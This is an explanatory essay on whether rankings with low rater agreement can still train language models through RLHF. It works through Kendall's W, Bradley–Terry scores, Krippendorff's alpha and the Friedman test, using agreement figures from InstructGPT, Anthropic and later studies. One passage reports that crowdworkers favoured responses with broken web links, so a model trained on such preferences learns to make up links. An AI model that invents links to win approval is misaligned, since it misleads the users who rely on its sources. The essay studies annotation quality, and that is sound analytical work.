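# Can low rater agreement still yield a usable aggregate ranking?

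## How human rankings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs for the same prompt (a user's question or request) and say which they prefer. Training then makes the preferred kind of output more likely. Developers use RLHF for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or good style. People often disagree about these qualities, but developers still pool their judgments into a ranking that the model learns from. Whether that ranking is a suitable training signal when raters agree so little is partly a statistical question, but it also depends on whose preferences the ranking represents and how training uses it.

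### One prompt, four outputs, five raters

Suppose a model writes four outputs, A to D, for one prompt, and five raters each rank them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rater 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank sum | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

No two raters give the same order. A and B get two first places each, C gets one, and Rater 4 puts B last. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.36. The aggregate order in the bottom row is still A, B, C, D, with equal gaps. The low agreement raises the question of whether a developer can justifiably train on that order.

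The bottom row shows the rank sums. An output's rank sum is the total of the ranks it receives, and sorting by it gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that awards an item one point for every item a voter places below it. A second way to pool the rankings is to compute a win rate for each pair, which is the share of raters who prefer one output to the other. All five raters put A above D, four put A above C, and four put B above D. The other three pairs (A–B, B–C and C–D) split three to two. Rank sums are related to these pairwise results because, with five raters, an output's rank sum is five plus the number of times a rater placed another output above it. Two raters put B above A, one put C above A, and none put D above A, so A's rank sum is 8.

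The Bradley–Terry model turns win rates into scores. It gives each output $i$ a number $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}},$$

which is to say that the log-odds of a win equal the difference of the two scores. Fitted to the thirty comparisons in the table, the scores are about 1.12 for A, 0.35 for B, −0.35 for C and −1.12 for D. The model then predicts that A beats D 90% of the time, although all five raters preferred A, and that A beats B 68% of the time, although only three of five did. The fit smooths each pair by means of the others. When raters compare every pair equally often, as here, the Bradley–Terry order always matches the rank-sum order. Its advantage lies elsewhere: it also works when raters have compared only some of the pairs, which is the normal state of training data.

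### From judgments to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the usual procedure into four steps. Raters rank or compare outputs. If several raters judged the same output, the developer pools their judgments, for instance by majority rule. The developer then uses the result to train a reward model, which assigns a score to any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

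A full ranking enters this procedure as a bundle of pairs: an order of four outputs contains six pairwise choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a last layer that emits a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and output $y$. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, write out the standard recipe. The Bradley–Terry formula supplies the probability that a rater picks the chosen output $y_c$ over the rejected output $y_r$, and training minimises

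$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the same curve as above. The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen output well above the rejected one. In the reinforcement-learning stage the language model then maximises its reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The penalty keeps its outputs in the region where the reward model's scores still mean something.

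Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its close relatives skip the reward model and use the same pairs to update the language model directly. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) used one of these relatives to train on a pooled ranking. For each prompt, Devine had GPT-4 rank seven outputs five times, added up the Borda counts, and kept only the top and bottom outputs as the training pair. In the example above, that method would teach the model to write more like A and less like D, and would leave out the disputed middle of the ranking.

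If each comparison has only one rater, pooling happens during training, as the reward model fits thousands of single verdicts from different people. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes an idealised version of this, in which the whole population has a preference over each pair, expressed as a probability, and one rater's label is a random draw from it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions the pipeline makes: that each person has a preference between the outputs, that the labelling task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree. The last assumption can be false.

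### How OpenAI and Anthropic collected their comparisons

Two 2022 papers set the pattern for much of the later work. One of them, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The team used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors as labellers. A labeller ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model's dataset covered some 33,000 prompts.

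Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so they are not independent evidence. Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. But 36 pairs from one person still reflect only that person's opinion, and most comparisons had just one labeller, "for cost reasons". Ouyang and colleagues note that with several labels per example, they could have seen where contractors disagreed, and so where one model was unlikely to suit all of them.

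For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's researchers collected pairwise comparisons instead of rankings. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses or, in a separate task where they tried to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers by spot-checking the quality of their writing, not by measuring how closely their choices matched anyone else's. At one stage, roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. The interface recorded the strength of each preference, but the researchers discarded comparisons at the weakest setting and treated the rest as wins of equal weight.

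### What the agreement rates mean

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (plus or minus 1.5 points). A second group, who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, on about 320 examples that the researchers suspected were a poor sample. That figure is weak evidence of how often two crowdworkers would agree with each other, though later papers often compare it with OpenAI's as if both measured the same thing.

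Two raters who pick at random between two outputs agree on 50% of output pairs, since the second has an even chance of matching the first. Measured from that baseline, 73% is a little under halfway to perfect agreement, and 63% is about a quarter of the way. The five raters in the table above agree on 57% of output pairs, averaged over every pair of raters.

The rate of agreement expected by chance depends on the format of the comparison. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, the researchers agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Random guessing would have given 25%, so these rates are better than they look next to InstructGPT's.

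An agreement rate is also an average over pairs that may differ greatly. A rate of 72.6% would result if every pair divided the labellers about 84 to 16, or if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and the other 55% were toss-ups. These datasets are quite different to learn from, but they have the same agreement rate.

More recent agreement rates are not consistently higher. The study closest to the example above is *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which panels of five professional designers compared the outputs of four image generators, pair by pair. The panels were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and three to two on 46.6%, which means that two designers agree on about 58% of pairs. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56.0% agreement on the persuasiveness of arguments, while *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% among human raters on 300 samples, with "tie"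 as a permitted answer. Agreement depends a good deal on what raters judge and how the question is worded. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately, but 61.65% when asked for one overall preference.

Some published agreement values are high because the researchers first removed conflicting judgments. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with large disagreements counting more) of 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. The 0.890 therefore measures agreement in the filtered data and is not evidence that people agree more than they did in 2022.

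We also shouldn't expect raters to agree 100% of the time, because people don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their own comparisons after three days. They made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 cases, and in 17 of the 29 cases where they had first called one response only slightly better. The sample is tiny, but if people match their own earlier choices about two-thirds of the time, differences in taste cannot explain all the disagreement between people.

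### Three senses of "usable"

Asking whether a low-agreement ranking is usable runs together at least three questions, and they have different answers.

A ranking is repeatable if a fresh panel of the same size, drawn from the same kind of people, would produce much the same order. A pooled ranking can be repeatable even when individual raters agree poorly. In the example, a new panel would probably put A above D again, but it can't be relied on to put A above B, because that order rests on three votes against two.

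A ranking is representative if it reflects what the people concerned want, and rater agreement is often the wrong test of this. Coyne distinguishes four roles for raters, who may apply the designers' standards to new cases, give evidence about a fact, give evidence about what a community thinks, or decide, with some authority, on behalf of a population. Agreement is a sensible check in the first two roles, where raters have something to converge on. When raters speak for a divided public, high agreement may only mean that the panel was too uniform.

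The choice of outputs to rank can also make a ranking unrepresentative. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the responses of 21 language models. In 60 to 80% of cases, four responses sampled from a model included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security, though many participants preferred such responses. They give the example of a user who writes about coping with a loss. Some people want an answer that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but a panel's ranking can't reveal this difference if all four outputs are secular. Even if every new panel produced the same ranking, it could still leave out what a large group wanted.

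A ranking is trainable if training on it improves the model. This has to be tested, because even a repeatable ranking may not improve the model. Bai and colleagues mention that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, since they weren't expected to check them. Other panels may well share that preference, and a model trained on it learns to make up links.

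Rankings can also be useful for training when individual labels are not very repeatable. A second InstructGPT labeller would have reversed the first one's verdict more than a quarter of the time. Training on tens of thousands of such rankings nonetheless produced a model whose outputs labellers preferred to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and labellers who had contributed no training data favoured it at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues state explicitly that the model learned the preferences of their labellers, who were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, and of the researchers who instructed them, not those of everyone who would use it.

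## Kendall's W and what counts as a low value

The agreement rates above compare two raters' choices between two outputs. Kendall's W is a single number that measures agreement among whole rankings from any number of raters. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced it in 1939, in *The Problem of m Rankings*.

### The formula

W measures how far apart the rank sums lie. When raters agree, the favourite collects only low ranks and the least liked output only high ones, so the rank sums spread out. When raters disagree, high and low ranks offset each other and the sums bunch together. With $m$ raters and $n$ outputs, the average rank sum is $m(n+1)/2$. If $R_i$ is the rank sum of output $i$, the spread is

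$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i-\frac{m(n+1)}{2}\right)^2 .$$

If all the rankings are identical, the rank sums are $m, 2m, \dots, nm$, and $S$ takes its largest possible value, $m^2(n^3-n)/12$. W is the observed spread as a fraction of that maximum:

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)} .$$

Suppose a new panel of five raters orders four outputs, best first, as ABCD, ABDC, BACD, ABCD and DCBA. The rank sums are 9 for A, 10 for B, 15 for C and 16 for D. Their average is 12.5, so the sum of squared deviations is $S = 12.25 + 6.25 + 6.25 + 12.25 = 37$. The maximum S for five raters and four outputs is 125, so W is 37/125, or 0.296.

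Four of these raters nearly agree, and the fifth has the order exactly backwards. Without the fifth rater, the rank sums are 5, 7, 13 and 15, $S$ is 68 out of a possible 80, and W is 0.85. Including that rater makes a near-consensus look weak but doesn't change the aggregate order, which is A, B, C, D. The panel in the first section had a similar W, 0.36, but its disagreements were spread over all five raters. A similar W can therefore result from one dissenter (or someone who read the scale upside down) or from mild differences across the whole panel.

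Ties need a correction. Raters who can't separate two outputs give both the average of the ranks they would have taken, which narrows the spread of that rater's ranks and puts the maximum in the formula out of reach. If two raters both tie A and B for first place, then put C third and D fourth, their rankings are identical, but the formula gives 0.9. The corrected version is

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)-m\sum_j T_j},$$

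where $T_j$ adds up $t^3-t$ for every group of $t$ tied outputs in rater $j$'s ranking. Here each rater has one group of two, so each $T_j$ is 6 and W comes out at 1, as it should. The correction is small unless ties are common, but researchers can easily miss it. Signorell, in *KendallW*, the documentation for a function in the statistical language R, lists the correction as switched off by default, with a warning when the data contain ties.

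### W as an average correlation

Spearman's correlation measures how alike two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. W is a simple function of the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of raters.

To see why, subtract the middle rank, $(n+1)/2$, from every rank. Each rater's adjusted ranks then have the same sum of squares, $Q=(n^3-n)/12$, and multiplying two raters' adjusted ranks item by item and adding up the products gives $Q$ times their Spearman correlation. $S$ is the sum over outputs of the squared total of the adjusted ranks. Expanding the square gives one term of size $Q$ for each rater and one term of size $Q\rho_{jk}$ for each ordered pair of different raters $j$ and $k$. With $\bar r$ for the average correlation between different raters, this is

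$$S = mQ + m(m-1)\,Q\,\bar r .$$

Dividing by the maximum, $m^2Q$, gives

$$W=\frac{1+(m-1)\bar r}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar r=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}.$$

W is the average of all $m^2$ correlations in the panel, including the $m$ correlations of each rater with themselves, which are always 1. In the example, $\bar r = (5\times 0.296-1)/4 = 0.12$. Averaging the correlations of the ten pairs of raters directly gives the same value, since the six pairs among the first four raters average 0.8 and the four pairs that include the fifth rater average −0.9.

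W is hard to interpret because it includes each ranking's correlation with itself. Random rankings have an average correlation of zero with each other, but each matches itself perfectly, so their expected W is $1/m$, which is 0.20 for five raters and 0.01 for a hundred. The example's W of 0.296 is not far above chance, because the W of random rankings of four outputs by five raters has a standard deviation of about 0.15. The Friedman test, in the next section, makes this comparison properly. The table gives the average correlation for a few values of W.

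| | W = 0.2 | W = 0.3 | W = 0.5 | W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 raters | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 5 raters | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 20 raters | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 100 raters | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Two people ranking at random get a W of 0.5 on average, but a hundred people with the same W agree on much of the order. A reported W is therefore hard to interpret without the number of raters, and W should fall as a study adds raters, even if people agree exactly as much as before. The average correlation between pairs of raters doesn't have this problem. It equals W minus its chance level, divided by the most that W could exceed that level. Kappa adjusts an agreement rate in the same way. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/avsp* notes that two textbooks, by Hays and by Howell, recommend converting W to the average correlation.

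The same page makes a common mistake in describing a W of 0 as a sign that responses are essentially random. W is 0 only if all the rank sums are equal, which rarely happens with random rankings. Two raters with opposite orders, ABCD and DCBA, have a W of 0 even if both chose their order deliberately.

### Verbal scales for W

Researchers often describe values of W in words, most often using a scale credited to Schmidt (1997). *Identification of Behavior Change Techniques and Engagement Strategies*, a study that used an expert panel to design an app for reducing alcohol consumption, gives the scale as 0.1 for very weak agreement, 0.3 for weak, 0.5 for moderate, 0.7 for strong and 0.9 for unusually strong. Schmidt was writing about Delphi surveys, in which a panel of experts rates or ranks a list over several rounds and sees the group's results between rounds. He thought such surveys in information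 systems research lacked a settled method and statistical support for their conclusions, so he proposed a procedure to provide both.

In a Delphi survey, labels such as "strong agreement" help researchers decide whether to hold another round. In *An Intervention to Promote Medication Understanding and Use Self-Efficacy*, the researchers counted a W of 0.7 or above as strong agreement, and the coordinator asked the experts whether they would continue until W rose. A low value in this setting means that the panel has more to discuss. Raters who rank outputs for training usually work alone and never see each other's answers, so they get no second round. If they did, a higher W would partly reflect movement towards the group's view, which a developer who wants independent opinions may not want.

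Other scales use different words for the same numbers. By default, the R function *interpret_kendalls_w* labels W with bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.20 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.60 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch were writing about agreement on categories, which researchers normally measure with kappa, and random answers give a kappa of about zero. Random rankings by five raters, however, give an average W of 0.20, which is the bottom of the "fair" band. *Development of a nutritional management protocol* (2026) uses a third scale, on which anything below 0.30 is weak and 0.30 to 0.49 is moderate. The first section's W of 0.36 is therefore fair on the Landis and Koch scale, moderate on the 2026 paper's scale, and not much better than weak on the scale credited to Schmidt.

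Researchers also describe similar values differently when they don't use a scale. *Developing a readiness evaluation framework for public hospital-led digital home nursing services* (2026) describes concordance as limited, reporting that W rose between two rounds from 0.150 to 0.196 for one set of indicators and from 0.144 to 0.205 for a more detailed set. In *Development of health emergency response capability evaluation framework for primary health institutions* (2025), W was between 0.161 and 0.199 over two rounds, and the researchers called the coordination of their experts satisfactory. Both studies report p-values of about 0.001 or less, which are evidence that the experts didn't rate at random, but not that they agreed much.

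### Krippendorff's cut-offs and the case for refusing data

Some researchers apply a stricter standard, which comes from a different measure. Klaus Krippendorff developed his alpha for content analysis, in which several people sort texts into categories by following a written codebook. It is

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower.

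These limits can be put on the same footing as W. For complete rankings without ties, the version of alpha for ordered data works out as

$$\alpha=\bar r+\frac{1-\bar r}{mn},$$

which is the average Spearman correlation plus a small correction for sample size. With five raters and four outputs, an alpha of 0.667 corresponds to a W of about 0.72, and an alpha of 0.80 to a W of about 0.83. So a W of 0.7, which the scale credited to Schmidt calls strong, falls just short of supporting even a tentative conclusion by Krippendorff's standard. In the five-rater example alpha is 0.16, and without the fifth rater it is 0.81. A strict analyst would discard the ranking in one case and rely on it in the other, although the order is the same.

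There are still serious reasons to refuse data below such a limit. There is no answer key for which of two essays is better, so agreement between independent raters is the main evidence in the data that their labels describe the essays at all. If agreement is poor, a researcher doesn't know what the labels measure, and collecting more of them may not help. For example, if raters choose at random most of the time and otherwise pick the longer output, any two of them will agree only a little more often than chance, but a large enough panel will produce a very stable ranking by length. A test against chance won't catch this, because the shared habit raises agreement above chance. This is a reason to judge data by their distance from perfect agreement, as Krippendorff does. Setting the limit in advance also stops a researcher who has seen a W of 0.2 from choosing whether to call it "limited"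 or "satisfactory". Where each comparison has only one rater, as in most of the InstructGPT data, the reward model learns from individual labels, whose reliability alpha estimates.

The argument is convincing for individual labels and for tasks whose instructions define a right answer, but it is a much weaker reason to apply the 0.667 cutoff to preference data. When raters choose between two outputs shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so an alpha of 0.667 requires about 83% agreement and an alpha of 0.80 requires 90%. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives an alpha of roughly 0.45. Under this rule, OpenAI should have discarded the data, yet people strongly preferred the model it trained on them. A high alpha also doesn't rule out a bias toward longer outputs, since raters who always chose the longer one would agree perfectly. A developer has to look for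 that bias by examining what the preferred outputs have in common.

The usual advice is to set limits like Krippendorff's according to how serious a wrong conclusion would be. Each label matters more to a content analyst who publishes a count of hostile headlines than to a developer with tens of thousands of comparisons. When a whole panel ranks the same outputs, the developer trains on the pooled ranking, whose reliability depends on the number of raters as well as on how well they agree.

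### The choice of outputs changes W

Agreement depends on the outputs as much as on the raters. In the first section's table, W is 0.36 for all four outputs. If the same five raters had seen only A and D, W would be 1, since all of them preferred A. If they had seen only A and B, which split them three to two, it would be 0.04. (For two outputs, W is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the win rate of either one.)

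Adding an output can mislead even more. Suppose a developer gives the same five raters an extra output, E, which is so bad that everyone ranks it last. The rank sums become 8, 11, 14, 17 and 25, and W rises from 0.36 to 0.68. But the raters still rank A, B, C and D as before, and the developer knows no more about which of those four to train on. Conversely, outputs sampled from one well-trained model will often be similar in quality, so the developer can expect a low W even from careful raters.

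Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with real judgments in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. Five experts read long answers to scientific questions, three at a time, and ranked them with gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The answers came from six AI systems, and two experts judged each set. The researchers broke the rankings into pairwise comparisons and measured simple agreement between experts, not W.

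| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| The two best | 55.3% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% |
| The strongest and the weakest | 73.1% |

Every row used the same experts and instructions, so the 18-point difference between the last row and the two best systems comes from the choice of systems and from sampling error. Sampling error may account for a fair part of it, because the study collected 600 pairs across the 15 possible pairings of six systems, or about 40 for any two systems if the researchers sampled evenly. They also chose the strong and weak systems from the final human ranking, which drew on the same judgments, and this probably raised the agreement somewhat. Still, the difference is in the expected direction, and Hwang and colleagues recommend reading agreement figures in the context of the systems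 compared.

Their 55.0% isn't directly comparable to InstructGPT's 72.6% either, because the experts could call a tie, and the researchers counted it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that half credit for such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right as described, because even half credit for all the remaining 45% of pairs would raise it to only 77.5%. Whatever the correct figure, the way ties are counted clearly affects agreement a good deal.

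W can also be low when raters agree about quality. In *An external peer review instrument for Korean Medicine clinical practice guideline drafts* (2026), experts rated nearly every item at the top of the scale. The researchers concluded that the experts agreed strongly and that W was low only because the items barely differed. W can even fall below its chance level in such cases. For example, if five experts rate ten items, and each gives one item a point less than the top mark, a different item for each expert, and the top mark to the rest, any two experts agree on eight of the ten marks. Yet W, corrected for ties, is 0.11, below the chance level of 0.20. To a developer, such ratings would mean that all the outputs are good and their order hardly matters. W can't distinguish this case from one in which raters have strong and conflicting opinions, because ranks leave out how good each output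 is.

### Few comparisons per rater

Every example so far assumes that each rater ranked every output. Preference data are usually much thinner, and the gaps affect W too.

In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 390 short messages to rebut pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine, 130 for each of three claims. Five politics students compared the messages in pairs for persuasiveness, emotional engagement and how likely people were to share them. To cover as many pairs as possible, the researchers gave each student 170 pairs per claim, about 2% of the 8,385 possible. No two students judged the same pair, so their agreement can't be measured directly.

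The researchers instead fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each student's choices to infer a ranking for each student. They computed W over the 89 to 95 messages per claim that all five students had seen. The average W was 0.376 for persuasiveness, 0.374 for emotional engagement and 0.237 for shareability. Five raters ranking at random would average a W of 0.20, so these values correspond to correlations between students of about 0.22, 0.22 and 0.05. The students agreed slightly on persuasiveness and emotional engagement, and hardly at all on shareability.

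Kronfeld and colleagues argue that W understates the students' real agreement, because each student saw a given message only two or three times. The reasoning is sound up to a point. With so few comparisons, a message's position depends heavily on which other messages it was compared with, and this noise weakens the correlation between any two students' rankings. For example, if noise had halved an underlying correlation of 0.32, the result would be 0.16, which corresponds to the study's overall W of 0.329. The underlying W would then be about 0.46. But they go too far in calling the observed W a lower bound, because noise pulls W towards $1/m$ only on average, and any single estimate can be too high by chance. The data also don't show how much agreement the noise has hidden. The shareability result could come from people with no shared view of what spreads online, or from people with a moderate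 shared view and too few comparisons to show it.

W can't measure agreement when each comparison or ranking has a single rater. With $m=1$ the formula always gives 1, because one ranking agrees perfectly with itself, and the average correlation between raters is undefined (0/0). Pooling all the labels doesn't help, since W requires at least two people to rank the same outputs.

Researchers have several alternatives, and most of them require some overlap between raters:

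- A developer can give a random sample of the comparisons to a second rater and report the agreement rate, preferably with kappa to correct for chance.
- Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing answers, and uses every output that at least two people have judged.
- If raters share some outputs but not all, the method that Signorell documents averages the Spearman correlations between raters over the outputs they share and converts the result to a generalised W.
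- If the developer can plan the collection, a balanced design, in which each rater ranks the same number of outputs and every pair of outputs appears together equally often, has its own version of W.
- With no shared comparisons at all, researchers can fit a score model to each rater and compare the scores, as Kronfeld and colleagues did, provided that each rater has judged enough pairs to give a stable ranking.

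## What the Friedman test shows and does not show

The five raters in the last section had a W of 0.296, and random rankings would often produce a W at least that high. The p-value from the Friedman test estimates how often. Researchers usually report it next to W, and some textbooks treat a small p-value as a reason to trust the pooled order.

### The null hypothesis and the statistic

Under the null hypothesis, raters have nothing in common. Each one draws an order at random from the $n!$ possible orders, independently of everyone else, so the rank sums differ only by luck. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, distinguishes two ways of stating this. Friedman's version is about the items, which don't really differ, and Kendall's is about the raters, whose rankings are independent of one another. Both lead to the same statistic:

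$$\chi^2_F=m(n-1)W .$$

Random rankings have an expected W of $1/m$, so the statistic averages $n-1$ under the null hypothesis, however many raters there are. With enough raters, it follows a chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, because the rank sums have a fixed total and only $n-1$ of them can vary freely. For four outputs, that means 3 degrees of freedom, and random rankings produce a statistic above 7.81 only 5% of the time.

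For the five raters, the statistic is 5 × 3 × 0.296 = 4.44, with a p-value of about 0.22. For the panel in the first section, which has a W of 0.36, the statistic is 5.4, with a p-value of about 0.14. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level.

### Exact p-values for small panels

The chi-square distribution is a poor approximation for small panels. Suppose two raters rank four outputs identically. There are 24 possible orders, so if the second rater had ranked at random, the exact probability of a perfect match would be 1/24, or 0.042. But the Friedman statistic is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, for which the chi-square distribution gives a p-value of 0.11. Since 6 is the highest possible value for two raters and four outputs, no result from such a panel could be significant at the 0.05 level under this approximation.

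In *The Statistical Analysis of Ranked Data*, a report for the US Air Force, Rider (1952) works through a similar case with three rankings of five objects. The exact p-value is 0.026, but the chi-square approximation's result isn't significant at the 5% level. Rider concludes that the approximation is unsafe for seven or fewer items.

Legendre's simulations suggest that the number of raters matters more. He generated random rankings of 5 to 100 items by 2 to 30 raters, with 10,000 simulated datasets for each combination. A sound test should reject the null hypothesis in 5% of these datasets. With fewer than 20 raters, the chi-square test rejected it less often than that, whatever the number of items, so it would miss real agreement more often than it should.

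A permutation test avoids the problem. A computer shuffles each rater's ranks separately, recalculates the statistic and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of all the statistics, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. This test had the correct error rate throughout Legendre's simulations. Five raters ranking four outputs can produce only about eight million sets of rankings, so a computer can also go through all of them and calculate the exact p-value.

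### Weak agreement can be highly significant

Suppose a hundred raters rank four outputs, and the rank sums are 205 for A, 235 for B, 265 for C and 295 for D. The average is 250, so $S$ is 4,500 out of a possible 50,000 and W is 0.09. The Friedman statistic is 100 × 3 × 0.09 = 27, and p is below 0.0001. These raters agree less than the five did (their average correlation is 0.08, against 0.12), but their result is highly significant, while the five raters' result was not close to significance.

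The reason is easier to see with the statistic written in terms of the average correlation between raters, $\bar r$:

$$\chi^2_F=(n-1)\big[1+(m-1)\,\bar r\,\big].$$

For any positive $\bar r$, the statistic grows with the number of raters and eventually passes the significance threshold. The table gives the smallest W that is significant at the 5% level for four outputs, using the chi-square threshold.

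| Raters | Smallest significant W | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The p-value therefore measures the evidence that raters agree at all, not how much they agree. A reader of *Basic Concepts*, a Real Statistics web tutorial, reported a W that seemed very small, 0.03, even though one of three follow-up comparisons between items was significant, and was told that "small" and "significant" are different things.

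A significant result also doesn't show which raters agree with each other. The rank sums from the hundred raters could reflect a weak preference shared by everyone or a strong preference shared by a minority.

### Which outputs the test separates

Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the rankings weren't all random, but it doesn't establish the order A, B, C, D. To find out which outputs differ, a researcher needs a further test. A common choice is the Nemenyi test, which compares every pair of outputs by their mean ranks. For the hundred raters, the mean ranks are 2.05, 2.35, 2.65 and 2.95.

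If a rater's order is random, the difference between the ranks of two given outputs has a variance of $n(n+1)/6$, which is 3.33 for four outputs. Averaged over a hundred raters, that difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{3.33/100}$, or 0.18. A single comparison would call for a difference of 1.96 standard errors. But four outputs make six pairs, and at that threshold random rankings would produce at least one false difference about 20% of the time. The Nemenyi test raises the multiplier to 2.57 to bring this down to 5%, so the critical difference is

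$$2.57\times\sqrt{\frac{n(n+1)}{6m}}=2.57\times 0.18\approx 0.47 .$$

The test separates A from C and B from D, which are 0.60 apart, and A from D, which are 0.90 apart. It doesn't separate A from B, B from C or C from D, which are only 0.30 apart. The raters have put A ahead of C, but B could belong with either of them.

A difference of 0.30 also falls short of the 0.36 that a single comparison would need, so the strictness of the Nemenyi test isn't the only reason for this result. A and B may still differ in quality, and about 245 raters would be enough to separate them if the mean ranks stayed the same. A developer who trains on the full order from the current data is assuming an order for three pairs that the data don't establish.

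The Friedman test is sometimes significant when the follow-up test finds no significant difference between any pair, a possibility that Real Statistics also mentions. If the hundred raters had produced rank sums of 227, 227, 273 and 273, the statistic would be 12.7, with a p-value of about 0.005. But the largest difference in mean rank would be 0.46, just under the critical difference. This can happen because the Friedman test combines the evidence from all four rank sums, while the Nemenyi test compares only two at a time.

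### Does a significant W justify the pooled order?

Textbooks have encouraged readers to conclude more than this. Legendre quotes Sidney Siegel's 1956 textbook, *Nonparametric Statistics for the Behavioral Sciences*, in which Siegel writes that a high or significant W may mean that judges are "applying essentially the same standard in ranking the N objects under study". Siegel adds that "often their pooled ordering may serve as a 'standard'", particularly when there is no other criterion for ordering the objects. Preference data usually lack such a criterion.

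A second claim comes from the tradition of Maurice Kendall, whose 1948 textbooks Rider drew on. Rider calls the rank-sum order the "best" estimate of the ranks "in a certain least-squares sense", and he doesn't require the judges' agreement to be statistically significant. In his example, three judges rank five objects with a W of 0.38, just above the 0.33 expected by chance, and he still derives this order from their rank sums.

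The least-squares claim is true of any set of rankings. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rank that rater $j$ gives output $i$, and $x_i$ its rank in the aggregate order. The total squared disagreement is

$$\sum_{i,j}(r_{ij}-x_i)^2=\text{constant}-2\sum_i x_iR_i ,$$

and it is smallest when the output with the lowest rank sum gets rank 1, the next lowest gets rank 2, and so on. This makes the rank-sum order the best summary of the raters' rankings by this criterion, even if they ranked at random. To treat it as the best estimate of a true order takes a longer argument:

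1. The outputs have one true order, which all the raters are trying to report.
2. Each rater reports it with errors that are independent of the other raters' errors.
3. The differences between outputs are large enough for this number of raters to detect.
4. Therefore, the rank-sum order is the best estimate of the true order.

The Friedman test checks only part of the third premise.

The first premise has to come from outside the data. Legendre says that W is suitable only when all the judges are meant to be measuring the same property, so a researcher who calculates W has already assumed this. Elkind notes in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* that people sometimes compare alternatives on several qualities at once. Suppose outputs A, B and C rank in the order ABC for accuracy, BCA for clarity and CAB for brevity. A beats B on two of the three qualities, B beats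 C on two, and C beats A on two. Without a way to weigh these qualities against each other, there is no true order to estimate.

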